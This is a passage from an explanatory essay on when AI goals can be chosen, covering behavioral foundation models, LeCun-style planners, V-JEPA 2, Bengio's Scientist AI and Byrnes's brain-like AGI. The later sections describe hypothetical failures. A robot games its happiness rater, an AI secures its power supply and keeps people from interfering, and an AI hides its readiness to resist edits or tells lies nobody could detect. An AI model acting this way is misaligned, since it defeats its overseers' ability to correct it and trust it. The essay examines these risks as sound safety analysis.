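The researchers gave the finished system 45 reward functions, 50 poses to reach and a large set of movements to copy. On the reward functions, it achieved 61% of the score of an algorithm trained from scratch on each one, and a larger version achieved 72%. Across all three kinds of task, the original system averaged 73.4% of the best specialised results. It took about 12 seconds to work out and carry out a policy, while a planner with a perfect simulator took at least half an hour and scored only somewhat higher.

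Fifty people then compared video clips of Meta Motivo and the specialised algorithm. On the reward-defined tasks, they judged that the two succeeded about equally often, although the specialised algorithm had earned more reward. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialised algorithm more human-like in 4%. Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute this to reward functions that leave much of the behaviour unspecified. For example, a reward for moving forward doesn't penalise flailing arms, which a system trained on human movement already avoids.

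Human text does much the same for a language model, with a similar drawback. Meta Motivo has trouble with tasks far from anything in the recordings, such as moving along the ground. It is biased towards what the recorded people happened to do, so it no longer fully meets the condition of neutral learning. A preference for walking upright is harmless. But if engineers needed recordings of people to get usable movement, they may well need recordings of how people treat one another to get usable social behaviour, and those would contain much more that a committee might want to choose for itself.

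### The newest results

Researchers call systems of this kind behavioral foundation models. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines such a model as working in one fixed environment. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, show how important this restriction is. They used a grid of coloured cells that a program can shuffle, so that each arrangement is a different environment. Models trained on one arrangement adapted to new rewards within a few attempts, but performance collapsed when the models were trained on several.

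A model that can't identify its current environment learns a compromise between the possible ones. The researchers added a network that infers the environment from the agent's recent experience, and this restored much of the ability to adapt. The problem was milder in a simulated humanoid. When copying movements, a model trained under varied wind and gravity made errors about 13% larger than one trained without the variation, and the added network cut the difference to about 4%.

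Their final system, MetaBFM, also trains on some ordinary reward functions. It can match agents trained only on those rewards and can also adapt to rewards that were not in its training. Grigsby and colleagues argue that developers can usually write down some rewards in advance, even if they can't cover everything they will eventually want. This is a compromise for anyone who hopes to postpone the choice of values, because the system will have practised the goals that developers can already write down.

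Other work from 2026 makes the basic method more reliable. Zheng and colleagues found that forward-backward training failed to settle on the right answer even in an environment with three states, because the representation and the policies keep changing in response to each other. They avoided this by learning only how the policy that collected the data behaves, and then improving on that policy once. Their version scored 24% higher on average across ten test domains, but it still did badly on some of them. In one domain, where a robot arm handles a single cube, it scored 3, while the best of the seven methods scored 30.

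*Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) investigates whether a sharper reward signal near the goal would help policies that get stuck there. *ABI* (2026) uses a representation learned without rewards to choose among the actions proposed by policies that other people have already trained.

### How far this is from a moral target

These methods now work outside simulation. *BFM-Zero* (2025) uses the forward-backward approach to control a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The robot can carry out goals given as reward functions without further training. Like Meta Motivo, BFM-Zero relies on recordings of human movement. According to *OMG* (2026), both systems have learned mostly basic movements, close to the level of controlling joints.

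Nobody has yet shown that a system can learn about a world with people in it and then accept a goal like honesty or respect. Network size is one part of the gap, and limited perception is another. Meta Motivo perceives only its own body, through 358 numbers that describe the position, rotation and speed of its parts. It can raise its right arm on request, but a greeting, a vote and a threat can all produce the same numbers, so no reward function defined on them can reward one and penalize another.

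Engineers could widen what the system observes to include other people and what they say. The problems described above would then be much larger, because the system would have far more states to explore and far more facts to fit into a short vector. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier expect that for large problems "some form of prior seems unavoidable", meaning that designers will have to build in assumptions about which facts the later goals will depend on. They suggest, for instance, that $B$ could track only the agent's own future position instead of the whole environment. That would make learning much easier, but it would rule out every goal that concerns what happens to anyone else.

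## World-model planners with a replaceable cost function

Forward-backward systems do most of their computation before anyone specifies a goal, by learning a policy for every task vector. A planner instead searches after it is given a goal, using its world model to find actions that should achieve it. The goal is a cost function, which gives lower numbers to better predicted outcomes. People can change the goal by replacing the cost function and keeping the model. Yann LeCun has promoted this design since 2022, and AMI Labs is building its systems around it.

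### LeCun's architecture

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, described an agent with six modules:

- *Perception* estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings.
- The *world model* predicts which states would follow from imagined actions.
- The *cost module* scores those states.
- The *actor* proposes sequences of actions and improves them.
- *Short-term memory* stores past and predicted states with their costs.
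- The *configurator* sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes two parts of the cost module. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures the agent's immediate "discomfort", such as damage or the violation of a built-in rule. The critic is a trainable network that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost, so it acts as a value function with the sign reversed. A planner that looks ten seconds ahead needs a critic to estimate the cost beyond that point.

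Suppose the warehouse robot worked this way. The perception module turns its camera images into a state $s_0$. The actor proposes some actions, the world model predicts the states $s_1, \dots, s_T$ that would follow, and the cost module scores them. The actor then changes the actions to lower the cost, repeating the process until it finds a low-cost sequence. The robot carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

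In the planner that LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, presented at Brown University, a task cost applies to the final state and guardrail costs apply to every state on the way. The planner therefore looks for the actions that minimise

$$C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(s_t)$$

For the robot, $C_{\text{task}}$ might be the parcel's distance from its shelf, and $C_{\text{guard}}$ might be very large whenever the robot is within half a metre of a person. If the managers want parcels taken off the shelves instead, they write a new $C_{\text{task}}$, and the model's prediction of how far the robot slides on a wet floor remains correct.

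LeCun argues that AMI Labs' systems "are controllable and safe" by contrasting them with fine-tuned language models. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he objects that retraining language models on experts' answers covers the common questions but leaves an endless supply of others, on which a model that seemed brilliant can suddenly fail. A planner doesn't need an example for every situation, because it checks each plan against its objectives while making it. Control would then come from the system's design. LeCun also expects people to keep directing systems that are smarter than they are, saying "we will still be their boss".

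The design does let engineers specify tasks late, but it leaves much less room to postpone the choice of basic drives. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost, which encodes those drives, to be closed to learning and outside modification so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour. A committee that took five years to choose the drives would therefore have to change a module designed to prevent changes. Engineers could still install a new module, but the critic would keep predicting the old cost until it was retrained, much as the Go agent's value function still reflected play aimed at winning. Retraining should be easier here because the world model can generate imagined experience.

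Planning over longer periods uses several levels, each with its own guardrails, so designers would have to translate each value into the terms of every level where it might matter. LeCun's example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. An upper level of the planner reduces the distance to Paris and sets the subgoal of reaching the airport, and a lower level works out how to get down to the street and find a taxi. The upper levels can predict further ahead because they leave out detail, so a rule against pushing past people has no meaning at a level where the plan is "take a taxi to the airport".

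### A robot arm that plans towards a picture

The best-documented planner of this kind is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's former group at Meta built. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture. Such a system predicts a representation of a video rather than its pixels, so it doesn't have to predict details such as the position of each blade of grass. The representation is a list of numbers that a network called an encoder computes from the video.

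Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. First, a network learned from more than a million hours of internet video and a million images by predicting the representations of patches hidden from it. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. This network learned to predict the representation of the next frame from the earlier frames and the arm's position and movement. People had operated the arm, not always successfully, and the researchers used no labels for the task, reward or outcome.

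To set a goal, someone supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner then looks for the actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that minimise

$$\lVert P(a_1, \dots, a_T;\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $P$ is the predicted representation after those actions, $s$ the arm's current position, $z$ the representation of the current image and $z_g$ that of the photograph. A program samples action sequences at random, keeps those with the lowest cost, samples again around them and repeats this several times. The arm makes the first movement, and the program plans again.

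The researchers tested this on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained on more than a million robot recordings and then taught to imitate the movements in the same collection of arm videos. Each figure below averages ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
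| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are small samples, and people gave the planner a good deal of help. For picking and placing, the researchers supplied three photographs, which showed the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The program switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. The researchers also tried various camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Longer plans are difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

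Even so, this is a real robot that can pursue a new goal without further training. Nothing in its training rewarded one outcome over another. It also shows that a system can learn from human behaviour without imitating it. Much of the internet video shows people at work, and the encoder learned a lot about what they do. With a small added network, it could predict a person's next action in a kitchen one second ahead, and its five best guesses included the right action about 40% of the time. Yet the robot arm doesn't copy what those people do. A language model's prediction of the next word is also its output, so a model that can predict a swindler's letter can write one. V-JEPA 2 uses its predictions only to search for actions that lead to the scene in the goal photograph.

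However, a photograph used as a goal fixes the position of everything in view, including things nobody cares about, and leaves out whatever a camera can't see, such as whether someone was threatened into signing a contract. It also can't express "never" or "ask first". Because the cost depends only on the final state, brushing against someone's hand on the way doesn't increase it, and V-JEPA 2 has no guardrail costs. Assran and colleagues suggest that language would often be a more natural way to give goals, but that would require connecting the planner to a model that had learned from human text.

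LeCun's 2026 lecture also presents a newer planner, LeWorldModel. Its training spreads the representations out in a bell-shaped distribution, which stops the encoder from giving every image the same representation. This makes the world model simpler to train but does not widen the range of goals. When LeCun explains planning to Manyika, he still describes it as specifying a target state and searching for the interventions that lead to it.

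### What the model leaves out

A system can have a world model and still be a poor candidate for a late choice of goal. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020, learned to plan in Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without knowing the rules in advance. One network turns the recent observations into a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third predicts from the hidden state which moves are promising and how much reward is still to come. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, training minimises

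$$\sum_{k} \left[\, \ell^{r}(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^{v}(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \,\right]$$

Each $\ell$ measures the error in predicting one thing $k$ steps ahead: the reward, the value or the moves that the search preferred. No term requires the hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen.

Suppose engineers train a warehouse robot like this and reward it only for delivering parcels. If it makes no difference to deliveries whether a worker sitting beside the aisle is resting or crying, the network can give both situations the same hidden state. A committee that later wanted the robot to respond to distress would have the same problem as the managers whose list of features left out noise, because no cost function could score the two situations differently. The engineers would have to retrain the model with a target that made distress relevant.

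MuZero's training allows the model to lose information in this way but doesn't force it to. In Go, almost any stone may affect who wins, so a model trained for winning probably keeps most of what an agent would need if its goal were to lose. The danger is greatest when the environment is rich and the first goal is narrow, as is broadly true of most commercial robots.

V-JEPA 2 has a milder form of the problem. No reward shapes its encoder, but training favours whatever is predictable. LeCun considers this a strength and compares it to physicists predicting the pressure of a gas while ignoring the individual molecules. He may well be right about planning, but a detail that matters morally, such as a half-second look of fear on someone's face, can be about as hard to predict as the movement of a blade of grass.

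### Pointing at a learned concept

Even if the model contains the right information, someone has to find it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute devised a thought experiment to isolate this difficulty. In it, engineers have unlimited computing power, and their only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. There is no moral disagreement to resolve, and diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the program learns its own model of the world, and nobody knows which numbers in that model stand for carbon. If the engineers score camera images instead, the easiest way to get a good score is to put a picture of diamonds in front of the camera. The engineers could build atoms into the model by hand, but then the program couldn't discover better physics.

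The last point leads to what Peter de Blanc, in a 2011 paper, called an ontological crisis, which an agent faces whenever it replaces the model in which people defined its goal. Suppose the engineers have found carbon in a model made of indivisible atoms, and the program then discovers nuclei. It now has to decide whether a nucleus with six protons and eight neutrons counts as carbon, a question that can't be expressed in the old model. De Blanc explored a way of translating the goal, in which the agent looks for a mapping, possibly probabilistic, from the states of the new model to those of the old one that makes the effects of actions as similar as possible in both. The agent then gives each new state the average score of the old states it maps to.

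For example, suppose an agent's old model of a corridor has two positions, left and right, with left worth 1 and right worth 0. Its new model has three. The new left and right ends behave like the old left and right positions. The middle behaves like neither, because a step left from there leads to the left end and a step right leads to the right end. The best compromise maps the middle half to each old position, which makes it worth 0.5. But if people valued the left end because it had a roof, and the roof also covers the middle, the middle should be worth 1. The mapping misses this because it uses only how the positions behave, not the reason for the original score.

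John Wentworth's "pointers problem", from 2020, describes a similar difficulty with human values. People usually value things in their own picture of the world, such as a friendship or a forest they will never visit, rather than sensations. To give an AI such a value, someone has to find the variable in the AI's model that corresponds to the one in the person's, and that model may not have one. For example, a woman may want the robot clearing out her dead father's house to respect his wishes, but a model trained to predict how objects move may have nothing that corresponds to them.

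If researchers choose the values late, they can search through concepts the system has already learned. But if the system keeps learning, the right concept may move within the network or split after they have found it. Specifying the goal with an example, such as a photograph, avoids part of this problem because an updated encoder can process the same example again. Examples are still ambiguous in the way the game levels were when the coin was always at the end, which didn't show whether the goal was to get the coin or to reach the end.

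### Whether a fixed cost can make an agent kind

LeCun's 2022 paper suggests several drives for the intrinsic cost. Some resemble hunger, pain and curiosity. Others are social, such as enjoying human company and praise and finding human pain unpleasant. In 2023, Steven Byrnes replied that whether the agent would be safe depends entirely on this module, and that the paper only sketches it in a few phrases.

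He worries first about the self-regarding drives. If the cost function penalizes a low battery and people might not recharge the robot, the robot has a reason to secure its own power supply and to keep people from interfering. Leaving out the battery drive wouldn't help much, because almost any ambitious goal, such as designing a better solar cell, gives the robot similar reasons. The agent may also need curiosity to learn at all.

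He then tries to work out how to build the social drives. Engineers could record what the robot sees and pay people to rate each frame for whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. They would train a network to reproduce the ratings, freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost. For this to make the robot kind, the rating network would have to generalise to scenes unlike any that people had rated, and the critic would have to generalise to plans unlike any that the robot had carried out.

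Because the actor searches for plans with low costs, it also finds plans that seem low-cost only because one of the two networks is wrong. In Byrnes's example, a robot finds that films of happy people lower its cost, starts making such films, and adjusts their visual texture until the rating network gives absurdly good scores. Searching through more plans makes this problem worse. Suppose all plans are equally good, and the critic's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of 10 plans will look about 1.5 points better than it is, and the best-looking of a million about 4.9.

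Developers can restrict the search to familiar actions. Assran and colleagues, for example, limited each movement of the arm to about 13 centimetres because the model had seen few larger ones. This limit barely reduces the usefulness of an arm that moves cups. But an AI meant to invent things has to consider plans unlike anything in its experience, so restricting it to familiar actions would make it much less useful.

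It is also unclear what a fixed cost module should take as its input. If it reads raw camera images, it has to recognise suffering from pixels, without using anything the world model has learned. If it reads the world model's internal variables, it can use much richer concepts, but these variables change as the model learns, and a fixed module will start to misinterpret them. V-JEPA 2 avoids this problem by freezing the encoder, but the encoder then learns nothing new. The engineers could instead update the cost module along with the model, but LeCun made the module immutable to protect against drift, and updating it would remove that protection.

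Roman Leventov proposed several repairs in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (H-JEPA is the hierarchical version of the design). One is an "Altruism Controller", a module that tracks how much of a plan's appeal comes from social drives and how much from others, such as saving energy or gaining resources. Saving energy should dominate when a robot plans how to move its arm, but people's happiness should dominate when it plans a whole day among them. If most of the appeal of a plan for the day suddenly comes from gaining resources, the controller makes the robot reconsider.

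This could catch a robot that had begun to hoard batteries, but not the film-maker, because all of the appeal in that case comes from the social drive, and the fault is in how the module measures happiness. Leventov's separate remedy for such errors is to add parts to the critic that judge whether a plan is sound by the standards of ethics, psychology, epistemology and other disciplines. The AI's measure of happiness would then roughly match what the people mean by "happy".

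Leventov admits that people disagree about these disciplines themselves, and that the controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it. One reader objected that the plan was too vague to program, and said that even if a single person's opinion settled every question of ethics and mathematics, they still wouldn't know what code to write. Leventov responded by proposing to train the agent on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" based on a language model, which would bring human text back into a planner that hadn't learned from it.

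### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, wants to leave the cost function out of the core system altogether. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. It has a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It weighs theories by

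$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory}) \times 2^{-\text{length}}$$

where the length is the number of bits it takes to write the theory down. A theory that is 10 bits longer than its rival has to fit the data about a thousand times better to come out ahead.

Scientist AI, proposed by Bengio and colleagues, is the most determined attempt at neutral learning so far. They define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another when the evidence doesn't require it. A program that classifies images by probability has no such preference, but it would have one if it counted mistakes about cats twice as heavily as other mistakes. Given a set of data and a way of measuring the length of hypotheses, each question has one correct probability, so a perfectly trained Scientist AI could not choose its answers for their effects. It also keeps no memory from one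 question to the next.

Unlike V-JEPA 2, the Scientist AI would learn from much the same text as a language model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how it could do this without acquiring human goals. A program first labels nearly all text as a record of what someone said. The system then learns "this author wrote that the Earth is flat", and has to explain why the author wrote it. It must always consider the possibility that the Earth is flat, but it will find better explanations. It likewise learns to explain threats and pleas for survival, not to produce them. If this works, a system that learns from human text acquires values from it only if it learns to imitate the text.

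It might also make the pointers problem easier, because people could ask about harm or consent in ordinary words. That depends on whether the system learns to treat "this person consented" as a claim about the world in areas where almost all the evidence is what people say. Bengio and colleagues assume it will and leave testing that assumption to experiments. They also specify what the labelling program must achieve but don't supply the program.

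Their safety theorem concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor, one that underestimates harm across many questions in a coordinated way. They prove, under stated assumptions, that

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the data about equally well, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. If one in a million were dangerous and training multiplied this by at most 100, the chance of training a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Nobody has measured either number. The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small relies on a rule that training never uses the effects of the system's own answers as a signal. The rule seems a good reason to expect fewer hidden goals than in a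 system trained by reward, but it doesn't give a number.

The usual objection is that the goals will come back as soon as anyone uses the predictor to act. A program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player if someone always makes the move it rates highest. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* describes a less direct route, in which the answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might be a list of steps that includes building an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answers and feed the results back in.

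By 2026 Bengio's plan included building an agent from the predictor. He told 80,000 Hours that people could do this by asking the predictor how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choosing actions based on the answers. This should suit someone who wants to postpone the choice of values, because the system learns about the world first and people then state a goal in words. The objection is therefore less damaging to neutral learning than it first appears. But it does show that anyone with access to the predictor could supply a goal, including people whom a committee would never have approved.

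Searching for good actions also brings back Byrnes's problem, since the search may find actions whose danger the predictor underestimates. Bengio proposes having the predictor estimate how reliable each of its probabilities is, and rejecting an action when the probability is unreliable. This doesn't catch errors in probabilities that the predictor wrongly rates as reliable. The 2026 theorem also doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor.

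Someone also has to decide what a harm predictor should count as harm and how much risk is acceptable. In Bengio and colleagues' design, a guardrail blocks an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of a specified harm by more than a threshold. They don't claim that the system would discover moral truths, so people have to supply the list of harms and the threshold. Deployers can revise both later, but they need a first version before the system answers any questions, because a guardrail with no listed harms would block nothing.

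## Brain-like architectures: choosing drives instead of values

V-JEPA 2 takes its goal as a photograph, and Bengio's agent would take one in words. Some researchers instead expect advanced AI to resemble the human brain, which has no obvious place to insert a finished goal. A newborn has drives, such as hunger, curiosity and a liking for company. Her values, such as paying her debts or respecting the wishes of the dead, grow out of those drives over many years. Engineers who built an AI this way would choose its drives, and its values would depend on what it learned from there.

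Steven Byrnes has worked out this possibility in the most detail. In January 2026 he revised his series on the safety of brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), and he summarises the changes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with a world model, and considers what reward function programmers should write for such a machine.

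### A learner and its teacher

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. A part learns from scratch if its output is useless at first and becomes useful only through experience. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series, he assigns more than 90% of the human brain's volume to a "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, forms a "steering subsystem". Genes specify its circuits, some of which run reflexes while others send rewards to the learning subsystem.

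The steering subsystem therefore holds the reward function, while the world model and the value function are in the learning subsystem. A squirrel and a person have broadly similar learning machinery. But the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards high social status, so they learn very different things. (Byrnes calls this example oversimplified.)

Genes can specify a reaction to a bitter taste, but they can't contain a rule about colleagues, because nobody can know in advance which neurons will come to represent colleagues. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains Byrnes's solution in an essay for *Asterisk*. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains "Thought Assessors", learned predictors that connect concepts to inborn reactions. Laughter might develop like this:

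1. An inborn circuit makes a baby laugh when there are mild signs of danger, such as tickling, in an otherwise safe situation.
2. A Thought Assessor takes input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and tries to predict when the circuit will fire. Learning keeps the inputs that help and weakens the others.
3. As the child's concepts become richer, the assessor begins to respond to jokes and awkward moments as well.

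Marblestone writes that there may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors. One of them predicts how rewarding a thought is overall, which makes it the brain's value function.

This may avoid the problem with LeCun's fixed cost module, which had to read either raw images or internal variables that change as the model learns. A Thought Assessor keeps learning along with the model, using examples that the inborn circuits keep supplying. But it can learn the wrong lesson, just as the CoinRun agent learned to value the end wall.

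### How good the neuroscience is

Some of the evidence comes from anatomy. Mammals have two visual systems, one in the cortex and one in a part of the brainstem called the superior colliculus, and Byrnes thinks the brain needs both. For example, mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. The genes can't connect this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex has to learn its own patterns and may store this one anywhere. Instead, they connect it to a separate detector in the superior colliculus that works from birth.

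A second line of evidence comes from cell types. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review recent atlases of the whole mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus and brainstem have a greater variety of neurons. Chen and Macosko explain this by Byrnes's division, arguing that a general learning algorithm can grow by copying the same few components, whereas each inborn drive or reflex needs its own circuit. They also cite experiments in which stimulating specific groups of cells made rodents thirsty or itchy, and case studies in which stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus made people suddenly feel despair, shame or generosity.

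Although the atlases are independent of Byrnes, he influenced this interpretation of them. Chen and Macosko credit him with the idea of the two subsystems and thank him for help with the writing. Their evidence, the great variety of cells in the hypothalamus, suggests that evolution put a lot of specific design there, but it doesn't establish the other half of the theory, that the cortex starts out blank.

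That second claim is the disputed one. In his summary of the revision, Byrnes lists several groups who would reject it, including most evolutionary psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules. Others compare the newborn cortex to a network pretrained by evolution. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the AI researcher Jeff Hawkins among those who accept the claim.

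Engineers could build a blank learner with a reward function even if the brain doesn't work that way. But the dispute about the brain matters to anyone who hopes human-like drives will produce human-like values. If the cortex has inborn ideas about fairness, for example, engineers who copied only the reward circuits would leave out part of what makes people moral.

### What the designer would choose

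The designers of a brain-like AI could write any reward function into its program. *Two subsystems* sorts the possible drives into three groups. Group A contains whatever an AI needs to become intelligent at all, probably including curiosity. Group B contains the rest of the human drives, such as compassion, disgust and the fear of spiders. Group C contains everything else a programmer might invent, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

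Byrnes puts compassion in group B because some people seem to function without it. He describes high-functioning sociopaths who understand the world, make elaborate plans and can correctly answer questions about what is honourable, but don't care about being honourable. If he is right, a brain-like AI could become very competent without acquiring any particular morality, which is close to what neutral learning requires.

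It isn't quite the same, because the AI would still need the drives in group A. Early in training, an AI with no curiosity would have no reason to explore. Curiosity alone might not be enough, since the AI could spend all its time studying the shapes of clouds. Byrnes therefore expects designers to add a drive to attend to people, language or technology, as human newborns attend to faces and speech. He thinks they could probably turn curiosity off later, once the AI had other goals and had learned that finding things out helps it achieve them.

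Hawkins has argued that a cortex by itself is harmless because, like a map, it has no goals. Byrnes agrees but points out that nobody plans to build only a cortex. Once engineers attach a steering subsystem, the system's goals depend on the drives they put in it.

He also holds that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes ultimately from the steering subsystem. One of his arguments is that if programmers set MuZero's reward permanently to zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. That is true of MuZero, but it supports his claim about people only if the brain is the same kind of learner, which is part of what his critics deny.

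### One step of indirection or two

Human values came about in two steps. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, which produced a set of drives. Each person's learning then turned those drives into adult values. The original aim could get lost at either step. Chen and Macosko illustrate a failure at the first step with caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Because the climate has warmed, the migration no longer matches the plants' growth. At the second step, learning can turn the same drive into different values, so two brothers born with the same appetite for praise may become a monk and a gambler.

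In *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of the series, Byrnes says he expects people to write the steering subsystem of a brain-like AI almost entirely by hand. That would leave only the second step, in which learning turns drives into values. One step is probably better than two, because programmers, unlike natural selection, know what they want, can read the code they have written, and can change it after a disappointing test. A company that instead used an automated search to design the whole learning system, including its drives, would bring back the first step.

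Writing the drives by hand doesn't guarantee a good result, and Byrnes expects serious trouble from both specification gaming and goal misgeneralization.

### Two routes to a well-meaning machine

In *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post, Byrnes distinguishes two ways to proceed. On the "controlled AGI" route, designers decide what the AI should try to do, such as inventing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and use rewards and other tools to make it try to do that. On the "social-instinct AGI" route, they work out which inborn circuits produce human compassion and conscience, improve them if they can, and build them into the AI. They don't pick the AI's final goals, but they trust this process because similar drives have produced many decent people.

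On the controlled route, if designers use only a reward function, they have to choose the target before training or retrain the AI afterwards. If they can find concepts inside the AI and attach value to them directly, they can postpone the choice until the AI has learned those concepts.

On the social-instinct route, people have to choose the drives early, because everything the AI comes to care about will develop from them. The values remain open for longer, but the AI settles them, so people have delegated the choice rather than postponed it. If a parliament took five years to decide, the AI would already have formed its own view by then. Some people might welcome this, since an AI with something like a conscience could keep learning about ethics as people do.

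Choosing drives also means choosing values in some detail. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes four social rewards that he thinks are among the most important in people:

| | Toward a friend | Toward an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| How the other person feels | Sympathy: their pleasure is rewarding | Schadenfreude: their suffering is rewarding |
| How the other person feels about me | Approval: being liked is rewarding | Provocation: annoying them is rewarding |

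He would leave out the two in the right-hand column. Sympathy by itself isn't safe, because an AI that wanted only to maximise people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. He hopes approval would prevent this, since in people it develops into pride, respect for what others want and a wish to follow social norms. Sympathy would have to be strong enough to matter without overriding everything else, and he doesn't know what that range is.

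The AI would also need some way to recognise whose feelings count. People seem to have inborn detectors for faces, voices and ways of moving, which also respond to some animals. Byrnes is inclined to tune an AI's detectors to people alone and rely on people to want animals treated well. An engineer adjusting the detectors would partly settle what humans owe to animals, which philosophers have debated for centuries, before any committee had discussed it.

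Giving an AI human drives wouldn't guarantee that it turned out like a human. It would have no human childhood and might be far more intelligent than any person, and neuroscientists may never understand all the circuits involved. Byrnes suggests they might realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry responsible for 80% of human social behaviour. He therefore rejects the simple argument that such an AI will be kind because people often are. Someone would first have to work out in detail how drives and experience combine to produce a conscience, and he says nobody has written that textbook yet.

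He worries in particular about what happens to approval when one side has all the power. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A very capable AI could devise lies that nobody would ever detect, so it would lack this deterrent. On reflection, he thinks his honesty has more to do with pride, because he minds being caught even in a lie that wouldn't upset anyone. He tentatively concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the drives are set up correctly.

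### Attaching value to a learned concept

*Plan for Mediocre Alignment of Brain-Like Model-Based RL AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) describes one version of the controlled route in which the choice does come late. Byrnes had no strong reason to think the plan would work or that it would fail. He offered it as the least bad plan he knew if someone published a working design for brain-like AGI the next day.

He begins with a person. Suppose someone you admire enormously tells you that the moon is wonderful, and you become a moon enthusiast. You look at it more often, collect pictures of it and would try to stop a villain from blowing it up. In Byrnes's account, your brain has attached a high value to the concept "moon", and this affects every thought that includes it. As a rough model, the value of a thought is a weighted sum

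$$V(\text{thought}) \approx \sum_i w_i\, v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the value of the $i$-th concept in the thought and $w_i$ is how prominent that concept is. If half of the thought of a moon poster is about the moon and half is about a wall, raising the value of "moon" from 0 to 10 raises the value of the poster from 0 to 5.

The plan does the same to an AI:

1. Engineers train the AI until it understands the concept of human flourishing.
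2. They look for the activity inside the network that represents the concept, for example by having the AI watch videos and noting what becomes active when someone says the words.
3. They check the candidate by studying when else it is active and what it connects to.
4. They edit the value function so that this activity gets a very high value, and reduce the value of everything else.

From then on, the AI should prefer plans that it associates with human flourishing. The committee would have had the AI's whole education to decide, and it could state its decision in two words. No other proposal for brain-like systems comes as close to the simple thesis.

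The weighted sum has a flaw, because the thought of a villain destroying the moon contains the moon and so should seem attractive. Byrnes answers that the brain reacts to the order of events, so a thought in which the moon exists and then vanishes gets a negative value. He admits he hasn't worked out the details. An AI that made this mistake about human flourishing would be extremely dangerous.

He lists many other ways the plan could fail. The engineers might pick out "a person saying the words *human flourishing* in a video" by mistake. If they set every other value to zero, the AI might neglect to recharge its batteries. It would then have to relearn the value of useful habits, and might come to prefer some of them to the original goal. It might try to stop people from changing themselves in ways they wanted, because they would no longer fit its idea of a human being. As it learned more,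 its concept of human flourishing might stop being a single coherent idea, and the plan gives people no control over what the AI would care about then.

Timing is another problem. The edit has to come after the AI understands human flourishing well but before it becomes able or willing to resist. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between these two points in which engineers can act. The AI's growing abilities would then set the deadline, whether or not the committee had finished. The deadline would also be hard to predict, since an AI that was ready to resist would have a reason to hide it.

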